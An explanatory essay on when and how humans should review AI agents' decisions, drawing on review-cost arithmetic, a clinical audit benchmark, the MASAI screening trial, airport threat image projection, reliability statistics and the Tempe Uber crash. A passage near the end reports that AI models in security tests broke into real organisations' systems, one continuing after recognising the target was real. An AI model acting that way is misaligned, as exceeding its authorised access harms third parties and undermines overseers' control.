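| Decisions reviewed | Share wrong | Saved per review | Cost per review |
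|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 2% | $6.00 | $6.96 |
| The 100 with 60% confidence | 15% | $45.00 | $6.70 |
| The 900 with 70% confidence | 0.6% | $1.67 | $6.99 |

Reviewing everything loses money, but reviewing the 100 pays well, and good calibration alone would not have picked them out.

Calibration matters if the shop wants to use the agent's stated confidence directly in the rule. For the $10,000 stock orders, a review by someone who catches 60% of errors is worth its cost whenever the chance of an error exceeds about 0.12%. Confidence stated in whole percentages is too coarse to show whether an order is above that threshold. The shop would have to measure how often the agent is wrong at each confidence level, and it could then use those measured rates even if the stated figures were inaccurate.

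The other five errors are harder to catch because they are among the 900 decisions the agent was more confident about. Any threshold that exempts those decisions from review also misses the errors. If an agent is as confident in some of its errors as in its best answers, no threshold will catch them unless it sends every decision to review. Chatrath and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models reported 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases.

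### What a better ranking saves

Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the AI data company Scale AI, measured how much human review different agents would need for the same job, auditing patient records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent had to find the evidence, apply the clinical standard, choose one of four verdicts and state its confidence.

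The researchers ran 16 systems on 750 cases. For each system, they used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold, below which a case would go to a clinician. They then tested the same threshold on the other half. A system qualified if the results showed, with 95% confidence, that the system and clinician together would get at least 76% of cases right.

| System | Accuracy alone | Discrimination | Share sent to a person | Reviewer accuracy needed |
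|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 29.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.68 | 33.9% | 85.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.71 | 61.9% | 75.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 100% | 76.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review to meet the target. Across all 16 systems, accuracy and discrimination were essentially unrelated, so a buyer who compares only accuracy learns little about how much review a system will need.

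The researchers chose that pair to illustrate the point. The bottom half of the table shows that a better ranking doesn't always mean less review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate and Qwen had the better ranking, yet it needed nearly twice as much review. Many of Qwen's cases had the same stated confidence, and a threshold can't separate cases with equal confidence, so the nearest available threshold sent far more cases to people than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence values, and no threshold short of full review met the target.

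No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would get 90% of the cases sent to them right at every threshold. They acknowledge that the true figure may depend on the threshold, since a stricter selection may leave people with harder cases. If clinicians got 75% right, Sonnet 5 would still qualify at its threshold but GPT-5.4 would not, as the last column of the table shows.

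Even a fairly good confidence ranking would have left many errors unreviewed. In the first half of the cases, Sonnet 5 was wrong on about 16% of the 50% it was most confident about, and those errors made up roughly 30% of its total. A clinician who reviewed only the less confident 50% could therefore have corrected at most about 70% of the errors, compared with about 50% if the cases for review had been chosen at random.

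### One reader or two

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial of more than 100,000 women in Sweden, tested a similar allocation. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned women either to this standard double reading or to a system in which software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

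*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) added the trial's main result, the number of *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round.

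| | One or two readers, chosen by AI score | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (the catch rate) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

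Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, while recalling only 83 more women. The difference in interval cancers was small enough to be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that the new system was no more than 20% worse on that measure, and it narrowly succeeded. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

The rates imply about 11 fewer interval cancers, compared with 76 extra cancers found at screening. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial hasn't yet shown how many belong to each group.

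The trial also can't show how much of the improvement came from the allocation. The software set how many radiologists would read each mammogram, but it also highlighted where they should look, and the highlighting may account for most of the extra cancers detected. The reduction in work clearly came from the allocation. The result is good evidence that a score can be used to decide who needs a *second* reader, but every mammogram in the trial had at least one human reader, so the trial didn't test whether it would be safe to have none.

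*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* gives reason for caution about going further. This separate study tested software that also scores mammograms up to 10. An older version gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% and left the second almost unchanged. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of those interval cancers would have gone to a single reader. The software tended to give lower scores to the cancers that people had also missed, and this kind of correlated failure weakens a second check.

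### Triggers that need no confidence score

An agent can be wrong even when it is confident, which is a reason to send some cases to a person however sure the agent is. The cost rule suggests choosing cases where an error would cause a large loss, because the shop can often estimate the loss even when it can't estimate the chance of an error.

The simplest trigger for human review is the value at stake. If a bad stock order costs $100,000 instead of $10,000, even a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of bad orders saves an average of $68 an order, well above the $7 her review costs. But the average loss only falls from $500 an order to $432. The remaining risk can be far too high even when a review is worth its cost, so the shop may also need to cap the size of an order.

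The average can also hide a loss that would put the shop out of business. Chatrath and colleagues allow for a separate limit on such losses, for example on the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases.

Review saves less when a decision can be reversed, because the shop can recover some of the loss. If the supplier refunds 90% of a mistaken order, the $10,000 loss becomes $1,000, and a reviewer who catches 60% of errors saves an average of only $3 per order. The shop can sometimes make decisions reversible, for example by holding orders overnight or keeping deleted accounts for 30 days, and this may be cheaper than reviewing each decision.

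However, the shop should test that it can undo an action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring an agent also doesn't recall messages it has already sent.

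New kinds of decisions need review because the chance of an error is unknown. An ordinary software rule can flag them, such as one that sends a person the first order from a new supplier or the first refund on a new type of product. The shop may have to keep reviewing them for a long time. For stock orders, a $5 review costs more than it saves once fewer than 0.12% of orders are wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, the shop would need about 2,500 orders in a row without an error. For cheap refunds, it could stop reviewing much sooner.

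### What Singapore asks of banks

In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework for deciding when AI agents may act. Under SAFR, a bank assesses an agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out. Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework covers how banks authorise actions, trigger human review and record decisions for agents that might make payments, submit trading orders or approve credit. As Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) points out, SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

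MAS proposed separate guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. In them, MAS asks financial institutions to manage risks proportionately, with human oversight as one of the controls, according to Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* reports that MAS issued the final version on October 7, 2026. It lists the requirements on oversight and risk management as taking effect a year later, and those on life-cycle controls a year after that.

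The phrase "in proportion" leaves a bank to work out which actions need a person. In a letter to The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, suggested deciding by the effect on customers, the value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. A large transfer to a new counterparty might need human judgement, but an agent assembling documents within tight permissions might not. Another Singapore agency, the technology regulator IMDA, also recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions.

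This advice fits the cost rule well, but it doesn't address whether the reviewer would notice an error. A bank can use stakes and reversibility only to judge where an error would do the most harm. IMDA partly fills this gap by also recommending regular audits of the human oversight.

### Reviewing the plan instead of the steps

A reviewer can check one plan faster than 20 separate actions, and she may catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single actions, although that doesn't prove they catch more errors.

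Wang and colleagues provide some indirect support. They used a language model to trace where the error began in those 95 failed runs of systems with several cooperating agents. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run but became visible much later. By the time a reviewer sees something wrong in the output, the agent may have worked from a false assumption for most of the run.

But an early error isn't necessarily an error in the plan. The researchers classified 13 of the 95 errors as arising when someone set the task's goals and limits, 24 when an agent was planning or changing its plan, and 34, the largest group, when an agent was carrying out a step. A person who reviewed only the plans could have caught at most 37 of the 95 errors, or 39%. The study looked only at failures, so it can't show how many good plans that reviewer would have rejected.

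The shop could combine the two. A person would approve the agent's restocking plan, and the software would stop the agent again before any unusually large or hard-to-cancel order.

### How much one reviewer can handle

Pan's letter cites a finding by the consultancy McKinsey that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. The figure is second-hand and covers one kind of agent, but it may explain why a bank would want to review fewer cases.

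The cost rule understates the problem because it doesn't account for how one more case in the queue may reduce the attention a reviewer gives to all the others. Suppose she checks 100 orders a week with an expected loss of $50 each and catches 60% of the errors, which saves $3,000. The shop considers adding 100 orders with an expected loss of $15 each. On its own, each of these reviews would save $9 and cost about $7, so they pass the rule.

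But if the longer queue lowers her catch rate to 50%, she saves $2,500 on the original orders and $750 on the new ones. The shop's total savings rise by only $250, while the extra reviews cost roughly $700. Nobody has measured how steeply catch rates fall as the queue grows in a job like hers, but the shop should allow for a drop by having her review the cases that would save the most per minute first, and stop before she runs out of time.

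But if the shop sends her only the hardest cases, the work may exhaust her, and she will lose the routine practice that taught her to recognise a normal order.

The evidence on tiredness is limited. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check two sets of 41 answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses, but also about choosing answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. These impressions followed a short session, so they don't show how people would feel after a year of checking only borderline cases.

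Selecting which decisions to review would also give the reviewer more reason to stay alert. Reviewers tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, and in the invented example 15% of the selected decisions were wrong, compared with 2% overall. With errors this frequent, she would find out sooner if she was missing them.

The loss of practice is the stronger part of the objection, for the reasons Bainbridge gave about plant operators. The MASAI trial doesn't settle it, because every mammogram still went to at least one radiologist, so radiologists kept seeing many normal ones. A clerk who sees only flagged refunds doesn't get that regular practice on ordinary refunds.

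The shop could restore the reviewer's practice by also having her decide some randomly chosen unflagged refunds without seeing the agent's answer. At $5 per review, 200 a month would cost $1,000. If 0.6% of unflagged refunds were wrong, she would see only about one error a month, so the shop would be paying mainly for the practice.

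## How can an organisation tell whether its oversight works?

The shop's clerk used to stop 150 bad refunds a month and now stops 10. The drop could mean that the agent makes fewer errors or that she misses more of them, and her record of interventions can't show which. If the agent now makes 20 errors a month, she is catching half of them, but if it still makes 200, she is catching 5%. A lack of complaints proves little too, because few customers complain about receiving money they weren't owed.

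A check can be useful even if the reviewer seldom intervenes. In his letter to The Business Times, Pan pointed out that a bank may need such a checkpoint for audit or accountability, as long as the bank can explain what risk the checkpoint controls.

Like the Dagstuhl group, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) judges human oversight by its effect on outcomes. A checklist can confirm that the clerk has had training, but not that she prevents any bad refunds. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum say that this creates a dilemma for anyone enforcing the EU's AI Act, because checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while testing people in the many settings where they oversee AI takes a lot of resources.

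### What to measure

A manager who wants a single score might choose the share of refunds the clerk decides correctly. But when only 2% of refunds are bad, a clerk who approved everything without looking would score 98%. The manager learns more from five separate figures:

| Figure | For the original clerk | How the shop can estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% of proposals are wrong | Work out the right answer for a random sample of all proposals |
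| Catch rate | She stops 75% of the errors | Plant known errors, or audit what she approved |
| False alarms | She flags 5% of valid refunds | Mix in unusual but valid refunds, or audit what she flagged |
| Wrong overrides | She refuses 49 valid refunds a month | Have someone else decide the refunds she refused |
| Time to intervene | Unknown | Compare the time of each refusal with the time the money would have left |

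Timing matters because a correct intervention can come too late. Suppose the clerk recognises 75% of bad refunds but reaches one in ten of those after the bank has sent the money. She then prevents only 67.5% of all bad refunds.

### Telling a perceptive reviewer from a suspicious one

A high catch rate can mean that a reviewer is good at recognising errors or that she objects to nearly everything. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, separate the two by applying signal detection theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. A manager can calculate a reviewer's sensitivity (how well she distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones) and criterion (how much evidence she needs before she intervenes) from two measured rates:

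sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The lower the criterion, the more willing the reviewer is to intervene. Suppose three clerks each judge 100 bad refunds and 100 valid ones:

| Clerk | Bad refunds caught | Valid refunds flagged | Correct overall | Sensitivity | Criterion |
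|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90 | 30 | 80% | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| Lenient | 70 | 10 | 80% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Untrained | 70 | 30 | 70% | 1.0 | 0 |

The strict and lenient clerks are equally accurate and equally sensitive, but the lenient one misses three times as many bad refunds. Her manager could tell her that a missed error costs more than an unnecessary query. That advice would help the untrained clerk less. She catches the same share of bad refunds as the lenient clerk, but she needs to get better at recognising errors. If she only became stricter, she would also flag more valid refunds.

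*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises evaluations of AI-assisted decisions for focusing on accuracy and on how often people agree with the AI. Neither measure shows whether the tool's design has changed how much evidence people require. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studies language models that oversee other models' recommendations, and similarly separates an overseer's ability to recognise errors from its general level of doubt. A long account of apparently rigorous work might make errors harder for the overseer to recognise, or it might make the overseer doubt everything more. A designer would respond to these two effects in opposite ways, but the overseer's accuracy alone can't show which has occurred.

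A clerk's sensitivity is how well she tells bad refunds from good ones, and her criterion is how much evidence she needs before she calls a refund bad. A test in which half the refunds are bad is a better guide to her sensitivity than to her criterion at work, because people tend to demand more evidence when errors are rare. To measure that criterion, the shop has to test her during her ordinary work.

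### Planting errors among real cases

A *seeded error* is a known mistake placed among real cases to measure whether reviewers catch it. Anthropic's planted commands were a one-off test of this kind, but many airports seed errors routinely through *threat image projection*. While a screener examines X-ray images of passengers' bags, software adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to between 1% and 4% of them. The screener presses a button if she suspects a threat and immediately learns whether it was planted. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

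The planted threats are also meant to keep screeners alert by making threats less rare and giving regular feedback. In the European Union, a screener whose score falls below a threshold has to do extra training.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these scores predict how well screeners find real objects. The study compared nearly 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

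But the screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted threats. So an airport shouldn't expect someone who catches 90% of planted threats to catch 90% of real ones. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners or following changes over time. The study also can't show whether planting threats makes people better at finding real ones, because all the screeners saw planted threats.

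Seeded errors can also reveal when attention declines. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, cites a study of airport screeners whose detection of planted threats fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. A shop could use the same method to check whether its clerk catches fewer errors at the end of a long queue.

### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose the shop plants 100 bad refunds and the clerk catches 80. Her measured catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 71% to 87%. If 200 of the agent's real refunds are bad, she might miss between 26 and 58 of them. Planting 400 errors would roughly halve the width of the interval, to about 76% to 84%, if she still caught 80%.

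Small declines are even harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 75%, the shop would need to plant about 1,100 errors before the fall and another 1,100 after it. The shop could more realistically look for large declines or combine results from several clerks.

Judging an individual airport screener takes more planted images than comparing groups of screeners. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflected true differences instead of chance. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for comparing groups, but they recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual. By the last six months of the study, reaching 0.8 took 324 images per screener, and more than four-fifths of screeners had seen fewer than that. It took more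 images by then because scores had risen so close to the maximum that screeners were harder to tell apart.

Seeding can also change the catch rate it is meant to measure. If the improved agent makes 20 errors a month and the shop plants 100 more, errors become six times as common, and the clerk may look harder for them. A shop that plants errors for one month and then stops would probably overestimate her catch rate for the rest of the year.

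### When reviewers learn to spot the tests

Airport screeners have reported that they sometimes notice planted threats because the threats look artificial. A projected bomb might seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle when everything else in the tray is lined up. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) measured how much such flaws help screeners by having 83 of them examine 600 airport images, with and without the planted threat.

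About one in six images had a visible flaw. Flaws involving shoes made no measurable difference, but odd alignment made threats easier to find. Without the odd alignment, screeners at the airport would have missed an estimated 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%. This bias is too small to account for much of the gap between results on planted threats and covert tests.

Familiarity with the images may matter more. The average score in the four-year study rose over time, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had begun to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, and the researchers recommend replacing more, starting with the easiest, once the average score approaches 90%.

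Planted images could cause a worse problem than inflated scores. Screeners who encounter threats only as planted images may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted threat. A clerk who has flagged dozens of seeded refunds could make the same mistake about the first real fraud. Airports counter this with covert tests, which also cover the manual searches that planted images leave out. The shop could ask a friend to return goods on day 45 and see whether the agent, the automated reviewer and the clerk together refuse the refund.

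The shop's seeded refunds should look like real ones and, ideally, copy errors the clerk has missed before. If the manager invents them all, they will test only for mistakes she has already thought of. The payment system should hold each seeded refund at the last step so the shop loses no money if the clerk misses it.

Some of the cases should be odd but valid, because seeded errors alone can't reveal false alarms. The airport study couldn't show how many rejections were false alarms, because screeners also rejected bags for ordinary reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid.

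### Finding errors that nobody flagged

A random audit can find kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses made with AI. In the shop, an auditor would take a random sample of the refunds the clerk approved and work out the right answer for each.

Suppose the auditor checks 500 of about 9,800 approved refunds and finds three that the shop didn't owe. That is 0.6%, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 1.7%, so the clerk probably let through between 20 and 170 bad refunds. She stopped another 150, which puts her catch rate between 47% and 88%, with a best estimate of 72%. The audit is less precise than a test with 100 seeded errors, but it uses the agent's real mistakes and also lets the manager estimate the base rate. An audit of the 199 refunds she refused would show how many of those refusals were wrong.

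The auditor should do a *blind second review*, deciding each case before seeing the agent's answer or the clerk's decision, to avoid anchoring. When she disagrees with the clerk, a third person has to settle the case, because the auditor makes mistakes too. If she wrongly marked 1% of valid refunds as errors, she would report about five false errors in a sample of 500, more than the three real ones.

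An organisation can also use two blind reviews of the same cases to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. The method, called *capture–recapture*, comes from ecology, where researchers use it to count animals. If each reviewer finds 80 errors and 64 are on both lists, the second reviewer found 80% of the errors the first one found. If she also found 80% of all errors, there are 100 in total, and both reviewers missed four.

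This method works only if the reviewers' errors are independent. In the earlier example, where each check catches 95% of the easy errors and 65% of the hard ones, it would estimate that about three errors had escaped both reviewers, when the true number was about six. The estimate is too low because errors that are hard for everybody are the least likely to show up when reviewers' findings are compared.

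### Proving that failures are rare

The shop might audit 500 refunds and find no errors at all. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n independent cases in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a useful approximation:

95% upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication. If the shop finds no errors in 500 refunds, its error rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 60 in every 10,000. To claim fewer than one error in 10,000, it would have to check every answer for three months, about 30,000 refunds, and find no errors. A single error would raise the number of refunds needed to about 47,000.

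*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that calculating a bound for each check and multiplying the bounds to save effort compounds their pessimism. But if the checks tend to miss the same cases, the result is too optimistic. Testing the whole arrangement together avoids both problems, though it still takes 30,000 cases.

Some failures have to be much rarer. Suppose the shop's agent could make a mistake that would close the business, and the owner wants this to happen less than once in ten years. At 10,000 actions a month, that means less than one such mistake in 1.2 million actions. To show this by the 3/n rule, the owner would need 3.6 million actions without such a mistake, which would take 30 years.

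Aircraft engineers have also faced this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long testers would wait to see the first failure in a system allowed to fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. The average wait would be 1.14 million years with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

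Butler and Finelli also considered fixing bugs as they are found and extrapolating from the rate of improvement. For six experimental programs, they calculated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Combining several programs doesn't solve the problem either. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, two will fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if joint failures actually happened once in ten million hours, engineers could test for 100 years, see none and wrongly conclude that the programs fail independently. Experiments can disprove independence when joint failures are common, but they can't establish it at the rates that matter here. The shop has a milder version of this problem. If each of two checks misses 1% of bad refunds and they fail independently, both will miss one bad refund in 10,000. To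 confirm that, the shop would have to plant 30,000 bad refunds and find that none got past both checks.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence a clean record should give someone with no other knowledge of a system. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing,

chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

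After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one, and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. Anyone who expects much better must be relying on other evidence, such as the developer's earlier successes. But even if a method has produced sufficiently reliable systems in all ten of its attempts, the same kind of calculation gives it only a 92% chance of succeeding again.

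Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that faster computers now let engineers simulate very long tests, but that doubts about the test itself then become more important, including whether the answers are judged correctly. They also deny having set one numerical limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

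A simulation could put the shop's agent through 30,000 refunds overnight, but the clerk would need 1,000 hours at two minutes each. The shop therefore has to guard against the rarest and worst failures mainly with limits it can test directly, such as a spending cap, or its owner has to openly accept a risk that nobody has measured.

### What changes after an update

The 3/n rule assumes that future cases resemble the ones already checked. A model update can break that assumption even if the new model is better on average. Littlewood and Strigini point out that trying to fix one software fault can introduce another, and that the possible harm from a bad fix has no upper limit. The only way they saw to become confident in a fix was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. By that reasoning, the shop's 30,000 clean refunds are evidence about the old agent, and the shop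 needs a new run of clean refunds to become confident in the updated one.

An update to the agent can also lower the clerk's catch rate even if she checks as well as before. Suppose three-quarters of the old agent's errors were wrong amounts, of which she caught 90%, and the rest were wrong accounts, of which she caught 30%. Overall, she caught 75% of errors. If the new agent makes far fewer mistakes with amounts, so that three-quarters of the remaining errors are wrong accounts, her catch rate falls to 45%. A change in the mix of customers or products could have the same effect without an update.

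Before switching, the shop can run the new agent on old cases with known answers. This would reveal new errors on those cases, but not how the agent handles requests unlike them. The shop can also run both versions side by side, let only the old one pay, and have a person examine every disagreement. This comparison would miss errors that both versions make, so the shop needs to repeat its audits and seeded tests after the switch. Pan adds that whenever agents take on new tasks, banks should reconsider which actions go to a person.

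After that, monitoring can show that something has changed, but it seldom shows what changed. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which people examine data from days or weeks of decisions. Systemic oversight can reveal a gradual loss of accuracy or a pattern of unfair treatment.

The shop could track refund amounts, complaints, refusals and the time the clerk spends on each case. If she normally refuses about 199 refunds a month, the monthly number would usually vary by chance between about 170 and 230. A fall to 150 would be worth investigating, but the manager would need an audit to find out whether the agent was making fewer errors or the clerk was catching fewer.

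Large failures show up quickly in such audits. If the share of the clerk's approved refunds that are bad jumps from 0.5% to 5%, an audit of 500 would find about 25 bad refunds instead of two or three. If the share only doubles, to 1%, the audit would find about five, which could easily be chance. To detect that doubling reliably, the shop would have to audit about 4,700 refunds before the change and as many after.

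## Who answers when the person and the model both fail?

An audit might show that the shop's agent proposed a bad refund and the clerk approved it, but it can't settle whether the agent, the clerk or the shop should answer for the loss. Little depends on the answer when the loss is a refund, but far more does when someone is killed. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber was driving itself when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A woman sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to take over in an emergency.

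### Six seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and the timings below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects an object and classes it as a vehicle | Looking down |
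| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision but holds off braking | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

Each time the software reclassified the object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never detected that the object was crossing the road. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber added the one-second delay before braking because it was worried about false alarms. By the end of that second, the software couldn't have prevented the crash within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, and relied on the operator to do that.

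The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no interaction. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time. It determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor both the road and the software.

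Uber had already removed several other safeguards. The car, a Volvo, came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones.

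The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing causes. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### How the law divided responsibility

The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame. US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors and the parties to any lawsuit had to deal with blame separately, and the results look very different from the NTSB's list.

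In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her office gave no further reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Her office had taken the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, so no court decided what the company owed them.

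Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported. The felony could become a misdemeanour if she completes probation, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. The NTSB had found failures by the software, the operator and the company, but the operator was the only person convicted.

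### A test that reached real companies

The second case involved no operator. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The tests asked a model to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The model's instructions said that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment.

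When a model came across real systems, it therefore treated them as part of the exercise. One model then recognised that its target was real and carried on in all four of its runs. Another suspected that it was on the real internet, but reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. A third concluded that its target was real and stopped, but only after breaking in.

Harm required both the human error and the model's action. With the connection closed, the models could not have reached anyone, and if every model had stopped at the first sign of a real target, the open connection would have mattered much less. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is plausible, but it is also the more comfortable conclusion for a company that sells the models. The set-up error can't explain everything if three models with the same false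 information behaved in three different ways. (The incidents weren't a controlled comparison, as Anthropic points out, and the scenarios differed.)

The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic found all three only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The two affected organisations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. The incidents involved only six runs, so a person who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. An engineer who instead tried to open a web page from the test machines might have found the open connection within minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that checking internet access carefully beforehand, or monitoring the runs as they happened, would have helped.

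Anthropic says it is approaching fixes to the testing process "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although Irregular was also involved. It also said it was helping the organisations to remediate, but it didn't mention compensation. Investigators who avoid assigning blame, as the NTSB does, probably get franker accounts of what went wrong, but they do not settle who should pay.

### The moral crumple zone

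In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people who operate automated systems can protect the technology much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a collision. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, despite having had only limited control over what it did, and the system's reputation survives.

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin calls the operator in the often-cited Tempe self-driving car crash a "liability sponge" and argues that her distraction shows how the brain seeks stimulation when monitoring a largely reliable system.

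The timing complicates that account. The stream began at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom during that drive can't explain why she started it. Familiarity might, since she had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and the NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. But she had more control than the people in Elish's account. Uber had trained her to watch for jaywalkers, and she could have braked at any time.

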